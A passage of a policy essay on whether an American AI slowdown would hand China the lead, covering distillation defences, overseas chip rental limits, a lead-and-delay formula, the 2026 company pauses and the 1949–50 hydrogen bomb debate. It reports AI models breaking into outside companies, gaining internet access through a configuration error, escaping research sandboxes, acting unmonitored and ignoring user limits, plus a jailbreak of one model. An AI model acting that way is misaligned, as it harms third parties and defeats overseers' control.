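Renting chips lets the follower gain from American hardware rather than American research. Until November 2026, export controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's best chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. According to 80,000 Hours, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 to use about 300 servers they had rented there. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so they carried it in suitcases, each holding 15 hard drives.

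### The defences against distillation

Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder in 2026. They hide their models' full reasoning, automatically flag attempts to extract it, and check any reasoning that customers send back to the model. They also moved to close a loophole found in August that had exposed the reasoning. Anthropic now charges for suspicious requests even when the model refuses to answer.

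Anthropic says the measures have so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and might cost the company 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI says its own testers, acting as attackers, used to recover hidden reasoning 54% of the time and now do so less than 1% of the time. Outsiders can't easily check either company's figures, and Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

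ChinaTalk describes several possible ways around them. Chinese resellers, known as transfer stations, offer access to Claude through computers overseas, and some sell their users' questions and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and models trained on these reconstructions improved greatly. Coding is especially hard to protect. A model usually edits files and runs tests on the customer's own machine, where the customer can see every step. A Chinese company can train on those steps and on the finished code, which it can check by running tests. MiniMax, which concentrated on coding by AI agents, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the early campaign.

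Companies that can't copy one American model may turn to another. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with Moonshot who says the company has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. So if only Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down, Chinese companies could keep learning from any other American company that kept releasing strong models.

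### The limits on rented chips

On 19 November the US Commerce Department began to require licences for data centres outside the United States that supply Chinese companies with more than roughly the equivalent of 750 Nvidia H100 chips in advanced computing power. Operators who already do so need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), and officials will decide case by case.

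The early reports come mostly from unnamed insiders. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on the defences against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and internally expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could then slip to mid-2027.

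So far these are mainly forecasts. Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to The Information. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, which suggests that Chinese customers have already pulled back. But Moonshot is looking for compute in Europe, and Z.ai has continued to improve smaller models. Z.ai says its new 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 matches models about three to four times its size.

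Kyle Chan told VOA that the defences against distillation will be felt first, because they affect the post-training behind smaller updates, while the limits on renting will do more damage to the large pre-training runs needed for flagship models. He expects the gap to widen in the near term, but says moving to domestic hardware could make China less vulnerable to outside controls over time.

Moving AI training from Nvidia to Chinese chips will be hard. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT has half the memory of Nvidia's Rubin chip and moves data to and from it at about a fifth of the speed. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than others on Nvidia chips abroad, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have already been working with Huawei.

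### Releasing later or researching less

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of American slowdown: later public releases, and legal limits on research inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. The table shows how each would affect the ways a follower can draft behind the leader.

| Channel | Companies release models later | Law limits research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | New models reach the follower later, old ones stay available | Fewer new models to copy, old ones stay available |
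| Copied methods | Little change, since research goes on and people still talk | Fewer new methods to copy |
| Data and training environments | Little change, since companies still buy and suppliers still resell | Fewer new ones, if companies buy less |
| Theft | No less to steal, and companies guard unreleased models for longer | Less to steal, and more time to improve security |
| Rented chips | No change | No change, or more chips to rent if American demand falls |

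ChinaTalk concludes that delaying model releases would probably preserve the true American lead and might even widen it, because American research would continue while Chinese companies had fewer new American models to learn from. In its example, learning from American models is worth about six months to China, and American companies delay their releases by an extra six months. Chinese companies then lose roughly six months of new models, and the balance between the two countries may not change much. American companies would lose revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies.

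Releasing models later has a domestic drawback. Fist and Khan warn that if AI progress sped up, the delay between internal use and public release could give one company a large advantage over everyone else in cyber operations or persuasion.

In ChinaTalk's view, a limit on research compute would take away a sizable part of the lead, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability needs several times as much compute as the last, so giving up a large share of its compute sets a company back less than one might expect. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling, cutting research from 64% of compute to 19%, as Larsen and Dean proposed, would set a company back about 5.7 months. A leader nine months ahead would still be a little over three months ahead, even if the follower made no cut. But that rate comes from a period when models did little of the research. If compute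 now speeds up research more than it used to, the setback would be larger.

ChinaTalk is unconvinced by the objection that Chinese companies need less compute because they use it more efficiently. It cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect companies with few chips to find better methods faster than companies that can run more experiments. ChinaTalk adds that American innovations far outnumber China's.

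ChinaTalk thinks the United States could regulate AI without an agreement with China. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project also expect a US slowdown to hold China back, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal.

### How much lead would remain

A simple formula combines these effects:

*remaining lead = L − d(1 − r)*

Here *L* is the lead in months, *d* is how many months the leader delays its progress, and *r* is the share of that delay passed on to the follower. The follower carries on at full speed if *r* is 0, but if *r* is 1 it slows as much as the leader and the lead stays the same.

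Suppose *L* is nine months, ChinaTalk's estimate of the lead when internal use is included. The values of *d* and *r* below are illustrative.

| Leader's delay | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.25 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 ahead | 4.5 ahead | 6 ahead |
| 12 months | 3 behind | level | 3 ahead |
| 24 months | 15 behind | 9 behind | 3 behind |

If a leader with a nine-month lead delays for a year, the follower must also be delayed by at least a quarter of that time, or three months, for the leader to avoid falling behind. If the leader delays for two years, the follower must be delayed by at least 62.5% of that time, or 15 months. In general, the break-even share is *r* = 1 − *L*/*d*, where *L* is the lead and *d* is the leader's delay.

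Nobody has measured *r*. The Institute for Progress's finding that distillation closes half the gap describes how much ground Chinese companies have made up in the past, and doesn't measure how much they would lose if new American models arrived later. ChinaTalk's six-month example amounts to an *r* close to 1. mtslive's *America First* makes a similar point in general terms, that if Chinese companies depend on frontier models for their progress, they wouldn't necessarily be able to take over once public American models slowed down. Someone who thinks distillation matters little would choose a value near 0.

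*r* probably also shrinks as the gap closes. A follower that is far behind has a lot to copy, so the leader withholds a lot by slowing down. As the follower catches up, copying contributes less to its progress. Once it is level, it has nothing left to copy, and the leader can't slow it further by waiting. Suppose *r* is 0.5 while the lead is longer than six months, 0.25 while it is between three and six, and 0 when it is shorter than three. A nine-month lead then falls to one month after a year's delay and disappears after 13 months. If *r* stayed at 0.5, the lead would be three months after a year and disappear after 18 months. The delay may also slow the follower little in its early months, since the follower can go on copying models that are already public.

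A follower that catches up also has to make further advances on its own, with fewer chips than the leader. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to have had this in mind when he banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a Chinese news outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap. The Information attributed the ban to ByteDance's wish to avoid angering the White House. Whatever the reason, a company that has stopped copying loses less when American companies slow down.

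This creates a trade-off for people who want both a slowdown and strong defences against distillation. The defences increase *L* but reduce *r*, because the leader's slowdown affects a follower less if it can no longer copy. Suppose they raise *L* from 9 to 12 months and lower *r* from 0.5 to 0.2. After a six-month slowdown, the leader is 7.2 months ahead with the defences and 6 months ahead without them. After a 12-month slowdown, the defences leave it slightly worse off, with a lead of 2.4 months instead of 3. With these numbers, the two effects cancel out when the slowdown lasts ten months.

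Release delays need a different calculation because they limit what the follower sees without slowing the leader's research. Suppose American companies keep models to themselves for six months longer than they do now, and the follower loses half of that time. The true lead grows from nine months to 12, but the lag between public models shrinks from today's seven months to four. Most published comparisons would then show China catching up while it was falling further behind, and a government that relied on them might abandon the delay for no good reason.

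### What compute could win back

Parrack argues that the United States can risk slowing down because of its lead in compute. He estimates that an American company with 3.5 times its Chinese rival's compute would do research about 1.9 times as fast. If it fell three months behind and kept that speed, it would catch up in about 3.3 months. It could also match its rival's research with about 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it used 57% of its compute for research, twice as much as its rival, it would do research about 1.4 times as fast.

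He also suspects that a steadier pace may lose little time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If a planned six-month slowdown prevented two months of unplanned stops, the net delay *d* would be four months.

Parrack considers three objections to relying on compute: that China might pool its compute while the United States couldn't, that export controls might fail, and that the United States might lose its lead by accident.

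The 1.9 figure compares one company with another, but Beijing could order its companies to combine their chips. Suppose the Chinese company has a quarter of its country's compute. Its American rival, with 3.5 times as much, would then have slightly less than China as a whole, so a project that pooled all of China's compute would do research slightly faster than the American company. But pooling every chip would leave none for customers. If the project got half of China's compute, the American company would still have 1.75 times as much and work about 1.3 times as fast. Chinese companies also train on a mixture of Nvidia and Huawei chips in several countries, which would be hard to combine. The United States could pool its compute too, although its companies are rivals and antitrust law might get in the way.

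The failure of export controls would weaken Parrack's argument more. A late-2025 Astral Codex Ten essay cites Institute for Progress projections of the compute the US and China would add in 2026. The US would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if the US allowed sales of advanced chips. The essay estimates that the kind of safety laws then under discussion would have reduced a tenfold advantage only to about 9.8 times.

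Chinese companies have often got around export controls. Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC produced about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a proxy company, giving China the computing power of roughly a million H100 chips. Chinese companies also stockpiled years' worth of specialised memory after a leak warned them of new restrictions. CFR reports that American officials believe DeepSeek trained its V4 model on smuggled Nvidia chips, but also that DeepSeek says it has too few chips to serve the model to most customers. But enforcement can work. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

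Critics of export controls say, for example in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, that the controls have pushed China towards self-reliance. The article also quotes Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, who says that efficient methods can't substitute for raw compute at the frontier. If he is right, the controls protect the American lead for now. But as China builds more for itself, a future American slowdown would hold it back less.

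The United States might also lose its lead by accident, because estimates of the lead vary so widely and nobody has measured *r*. Chinese companies tend to release models quickly, so their public models show reasonably well how close they are, but that would change if they started keeping their best models private. Recovery might take longer than the 3.3 months above, because a rival with a better model would have better AI researchers. If models were already building their successors quickly, an accidental loss of a few months could become permanent. A leader that relies on compute should therefore stop slowing down well before its estimated lead reaches zero.

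### Open-weight developers and rivals at home

Open-weight developers are less far behind. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. With that lead, the leader stays in front after a delay of up to four months whatever *r* is, but after a 12-month delay it stays in front only if at least two-thirds of the delay is passed on to the follower.

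Followers might slow too, because much open-weight development depends indirectly on closed models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Chinese open-weight models gain capabilities from closed Western ones through alleged unauthorised copying, and Western developers then train those Chinese models further. A slowdown at the frontier would therefore affect these developers after some delay. Sequoia invests in AI companies, and it also says that distillation does not explain China's entire lead in open models. The spread of open-weight models is a bigger worry here than a rival overtaking the leader, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A slowdown reduces that danger if it delays the capabilities that open-weight developers can copy, even if the gap between open and closed models narrows.

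The leader's delay would do little to slow a less careful company in the same country. The leading American companies all have plenty of compute and strong models of their own, so they depend much less on copying one another. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest American rival and delays its progress by six months on its own, which delays the rival by a fifth as much. The company would lose first place in less than four months and end up 1.8 months behind. If the law imposed the same delay on both companies, the gap between them would not change.

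## What AI companies did when one of them held back

Estimates of how a follower would respond to a slowdown depend on guesses about copying and compute, but 2026 provided some direct evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI each held back work several times that year while their competitors carried on. The pauses in training lasted between 11 days and about six weeks. Rivals had little time to gain from these pauses, because the leading American companies are usually a few months apart.

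### A promise to pause, withdrawn

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed safety conditions, required the company to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. The new version replaced this fixed trigger with more flexible responses. Semafor quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member who wrote of no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

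Here a company applied the argument against slowing to its own rules, citing competition. OpenAI's framework had contained a similar escape clause since 2025. Such clauses let each company loosen its rules by citing the other's actions, without breaking its word. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, suggested at the time that no single company could slow down unless regulators stepped in.

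That was too pessimistic about small steps, because both Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their work that year without any law requiring it. Neither has since promised to stop at a fixed point regardless of what its rivals do.

### Holding back a finished model

In the same month, Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview. The company announced the model in April but called it too dangerous for the public, and general customers got a comparable one only in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5, the version without safeguards, too great a cyber risk to release publicly. Anthropic held back public sale, but its own researchers could use the model throughout.

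In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches. Outsiders can't check this, and he had reason to overstate the loss. But The Next Web reports that Fable 5 topped every major benchmark on release and briefly made Anthropic the clear leader in publicly available AI. Anthropic probably lost revenue and part of its lead during the four months, but no rival had publicly overtaken it.

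The US government intervened almost at once, so it is hard to say more about what Anthropic lost by holding back. On 12 June, two days after someone published a technique for getting around Fable 5's safeguards, the White House barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign-born employees, and the company had to switch both models off for all customers worldwide. Anthropic said the technique had produced only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Any customers it lost that summer may have left because of the order rather than its earlier caution.

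The hold did not lead to general restraint either. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which was several months behind the leaders on Epoch AI's index. The next comparable step by an American company came in August, when OpenAI slowed development of its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this might be the first time a frontier company had committed to slowing progress on one of its own models because of cyber risk.

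### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down in August. During a test in July, its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Then on 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a different model, had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

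OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the work the company paused after the July incident. OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then allowed the work to resume piece by piece. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models.

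Four days before that announcement, Anthropic had published a 186-page report saying that it would not need to pause its most capable models if its safeguards were followed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. But by 1 September Anthropic had disclosed that it, too, had paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that they had to meet certain criteria before returning to their old jobs. Pre-training researchers worked on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing new features.

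Anthropic had found in July that its own models had broken into three organisations, so it had the same reason to act as OpenAI and may not have acted because OpenAI paused.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and announced that Astra was nearly ready. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI credits these large improvements to several long-running projects, some of which changed pre-training, so much of that work must have come before the August pause.

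The pause did less to improve containment. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run resumed, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training and internal use of its most capable models. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and faulty settings in OpenAI's services, and they escaped to the live internet. The company repaired the flaws and resumed on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI models, reported that in an earlier pilot review they had found a way for agents to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the vulnerabilities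 affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

During that second pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes this to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says the model had not reliably stayed within the limits its users set. OpenAI had praised the first Astra for respecting such limits only four weeks earlier, so the assurance it had gained about that model did not carry over to the next.

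Anthropic didn't wait for OpenAI to end its pause. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause and ten days after Amodei had called for slower improvement. Anthropic must have trained the model well before then, so the release can't show that the company took advantage of OpenAI's trouble. Chinese companies also kept releasing models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro by November. When Z.ai postponed its flagship, insiders blamed shortages of chips and distilled data, and nobody suggested that the company was holding back out of caution.

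OpenAI's rivals could not easily have matched its pause even if they had wanted to. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those 22 days, a competitor that meant to pause until OpenAI resumed would have had no public sign that it could start again.

### Anthropic's training delay

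On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January. He said this would give the company at least six weeks to protect its model file and improve the model's alignment. He would extend the delay if the work was not good enough by January, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Anthropic had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It had also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of some new ones.

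Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is substantial on the calendar, but the AI Futures Project expects the postponement to set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If that is right, Anthropic gave up much less than six weeks of its lead, and its example is weak evidence of whether a company would accept a real loss.

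The 14-day waiting period that Amodei announced is well below the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. Global News attributes the difference to pressure from investors. A company that waits alone loses ground it would keep if the law made every competitor wait, so choosing a shorter period now doesn't mean Amodei is insincere about the longer one. It does suggest how long Anthropic thinks it can wait when its competitors don't have to.

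OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* the same day, under the names of its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. It describes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman wrote that these limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human abilities grow. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), under OpenAI's proposal a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, starting with evidence that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and said it would publish its own figures despite their commercial value.

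OpenAI did not include a training delay or waiting period of its own in the statement. It said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. The two companies had offered different forms of restraint on the same day, and neither had taken up the other's. Each had written its text before seeing the other's response, so this was hardly a refusal.

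### Which steps rivals matched

Rivals quickly copied some steps, including the promise in Amodei's September essay to admit embedded evaluators. Karpf notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's wider proposal, and ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, reports that Altman pledged to match the promise on evaluators. On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord commits them to internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

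A similar pattern appeared when companies admitted failures. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins, and Meta reported one of its own on 5 August. Google reported on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

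| Step | Main cost to the company | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discloses a break-in by its models, July | Reputation, possible legal trouble | Anthropic and Meta disclosed theirs within 15 days, Google after about two months |
| OpenAI pauses some training, announced in August | Two weeks of some research, longer for its largest run | Anthropic disclosed a partial pause of its own by 1 September |
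| Anthropic invites embedded evaluators, September | Staff time, some loss of secrecy | OpenAI pledged the same, and six companies signed an accord calling for outside auditors |
| OpenAI stops training its most capable models, September | 11 days of research | Anthropic released a new model two days later |
| Anthropic postpones a training run and adopts a 14-day wait, November | Some delay to its next models | OpenAI proposed shared thresholds the same day but no delay of its own |

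The companies had to give up little, which explains much of this. Admitting evaluators takes almost no time away from research, and signing an unenforceable accord takes even less. According to Tech Trenches, METR had been working inside Anthropic since 12 August, a month before Amodei made his promise. Evaluators can hurt a company by publishing unwelcome findings, but Anthropic limited that risk by redacting most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

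But the steps that rivals matched differed from those they didn't in more than how demanding they were. A company can match a promise about evaluators the day it hears it, whereas a pause usually answers a fault in one company's own models. A competitor that hasn't found the fault has no particular reason to stop. Rivals are also free to invite auditors, but they could face an antitrust case if they agreed to slow their research together. Some demanding steps did spread, since both companies diverted researchers and compute to security during the summer. They had suffered similar incidents and employed many of the people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so they might well have done so even if neither had known what the other was doing.

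Share listings may also have affected these decisions. Anthropic was preparing to go public during most of these events and did so on 19 November, and OpenAI was preparing too. Before a listing, a company may slow down to avoid a disaster that would ruin the sale, or to impress investors who fear one, but it also has a reason to keep releasing products. Because incidents, staff pressure and listings overlapped, five or six cases can't show how much any of them mattered.

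A cleaner test would be a company that held back when nothing had gone wrong and its main rival was working at full speed. Anthropic's November delay comes closest, but OpenAI had just lost weeks to its own problems, as Roger Dearnaley points out in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Dearnaley also thinks that new defences against distillation had made Chinese competition less worrying. If so, Anthropic chose a moment when waiting carried little competitive risk. That is sensible, but it doesn't show what a company would do when the risk was high. Nothing that happened in 2026 tests how rivals would behave during a year-long slowdown.

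### Amodei's "race to the top"

Amodei expects competition for recruits to be only one of the ways Anthropic makes its rivals more careful. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques it publishes, and its detailed public accounts of the risks help outsiders supervise the industry. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe one, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to do the right thing.

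The evaluators are his best example. A rival made the same promise, and an industry-wide accord on similar steps followed within weeks. The withdrawn pause pledge is a counterexample. Anthropic dropped that burdensome rule when it saw its competitors "blazing ahead", instead of getting them to adopt it. On this evidence, the race to the top spreads practices that are easy to adopt, and there is no clear case of it spreading a burdensome one.

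The part of the theory about talent has better support, though the clearest example comes from OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. The company had recently lost staff including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and its former head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam. If Freedman is right, researchers can make a company slow down by threatening to leave, but only while they have a more careful employer to go to. Anthropic's existence may therefore have contributed to OpenAI's pause even if OpenAI wasn't imitating it. Fortune (2026) described the two companies in September as competing to show which was more attuned to safety, while trying not to slow so much that they lost customers.

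Mowshowitz doubts that this approach does more good than harm. As he sees it, Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to set a good example, which drives others to race too. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he sees limited benefit in raising other companies to them. He also notes that Amodei admits the method still works from second place, only less powerfully, which weakens the case for staying in front. A company could keep publishing safety work and attracting careful researchers while staying a few months behind the leader, and it would speed up the race less. Neither Mowshowitz nor Amodei has measured how much influence a company gains by being first, or how much it speeds up everyone else.

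METR's study of Anthropic found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. METR did the study between mid-August and late October, when Anthropic was calling for the industry to slow down. The finding doesn't prove bad faith, because capabilities can accelerate even at a company that wants a speed limit. But a two-week wait for each new model is small compared with a doubling of speed.

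### Whether the companies were serving themselves

Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case against taking the November delay at face value. Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in the prospectus for its share sale, saying that it had "recently" chosen to delay the pre-training of a new model by more than a month. The prospectus presented the delay as a risk for investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. Five weeks later, after a listing that raised $81 billion, the same delay reappeared as an example of safety leadership. Anthropic's shares rose about 10% on the day of the essay, but an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the essay's effect on the price is unclear. Still, investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a serious loss.

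Anthropic also kept releasing products. Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten days before the listing. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post wonders whether Anthropic had finished pre-training its latest models and was due to spend its compute on post-training anyway. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, lists other explanations that cynics offered for the August slowdowns. The companies might have wanted to shut out newcomers or cut their spending before going public, or they might have run short of compute. Siegler also takes seriously the possibility that what they saw had frightened them.

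Some of these doubts have answers. Tech Trenches itself accepts that something really moved, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Another commenter argues that an employee would expose a pause that was only a cover for racing ahead. Anthropic's continued sales don't contradict the delay, since it never said it would stop selling its existing models. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes pacing as giving a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length. By her definition, what matters is whether the companies finished the safety work before going on. OpenAI's September incident suggests that OpenAI had not finished that work the first time.

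Critics also ask why Anthropic doesn't simply stop if it is so worried. Dearnaley answers with invented but reasonable numbers. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic gets there first and 60% if someone else does. A unilateral stop that was certain to give up first place would lower that chance by 20 percentage points. A short delay that raised a rival's chance of being first by five points would lower it by only 0.05 × 0.20, or one point, and a modest improvement in Anthropic's own safety would make up for that. Dearnaley's numbers therefore support Anthropic's refusal to stop for good, but they also support longer delays than the one it chose, as long as the extra time really reduced the risk. The argument depends on Anthropic being the safer company, which its competitors would dispute.

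The criticism about regulation is harder to dismiss. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company would revise any that got in its way. Under these proposals, the government would require everyone to undergo the kind of testing Anthropic already does. Tech Trenches adds that a company with billions from a share sale can easily cover the cost, while a challenger near the frontier would pay the same with far less money. Karpf also expects evaluators to be captured, because people who work in Anthropic's offices for a fraction of its salaries will eventually apply for jobs there. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but banks host them because the state requires it.

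A waiting period would not favour the leader in the same way, because the company whose newest models speed up research the most would lose the most time. Amodei's proposals also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, let states pass stricter rules and leave companies liable for the harm they do. An incumbent that only wanted protection would have little reason to ask for the last two.

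But in October, Politico reported on a different proposal, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting privately in Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After criticism, an Anthropic policy official said the company would change the language on state rules. Six weeks later, Amodei's essay proposed a government agency with the power to block models and a federal law that would set a floor. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may have asked for less where it expected the text to become law.

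## What rival states did when one side held back weapons work

Governments have held back weapons work for much longer than the AI companies held back in 2026, and historians can now read many of the records of what the rival was doing at the time. In five cases between 1949 and 1991, they know fairly well who held back, on what terms, whether the rival could see it, and what the rival did next. They are less sure why the rival responded as it did, because other events at the time may also have influenced it.

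### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. A group of American scientists and politicians, led by the physicist Edward Teller, wanted to respond by building a hydrogen bomb as fast as possible. An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light ones. Adding fuel can increase a hydrogen bomb's power almost without limit. Scientists expected it to be up to a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan.

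The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, put the question to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949). Eight of the committee's nine members met that October under J. Robert Oppenheimer. All eight opposed an all-out programme, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Six wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build it, while Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi wanted the president to condemn the weapon and invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it.

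Both groups considered what would happen if the Soviet Union went ahead anyway. The six wrote that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with the new weapon. Fermi and Rabi added that the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors. While proposing to give up one weapon, the committee also called for faster work on atomic bombs, including ones for battlefield use.

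Supporters of the hydrogen bomb made an early version of the argument against slowing AI. Herbert York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* summarises their view that Soviet success was only a matter of time, so holding back would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. President Truman sided with them on 31 January 1950, so nobody knows how Moscow would have responded to restraint.

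Soviet scientists had been studying the hydrogen bomb for several years by then. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, a history by Goncharov, one of the Soviet designers, traces the work back to spy reports that began to arrive in 1945. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, gave a Soviet agent a detailed description of American ideas for the bomb. Soviet leaders took it as evidence that the United States might be close to a major advance, and in June they ordered studies of whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. That autumn Andrei Sakharov thought of the "layer cake", a design that alternated layers of uranium and fusion fuel.

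The Soviet Union had not yet decided to build a hydrogen bomb when Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would work on one. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, Soviet scientists had drawn up recommendations for a larger programme by mid-1949, but officials put off any new decision until Truman's announcement. The committee in charge of the Soviet nuclear programme discussed the matter within four days, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered its scientists to develop the weapon.

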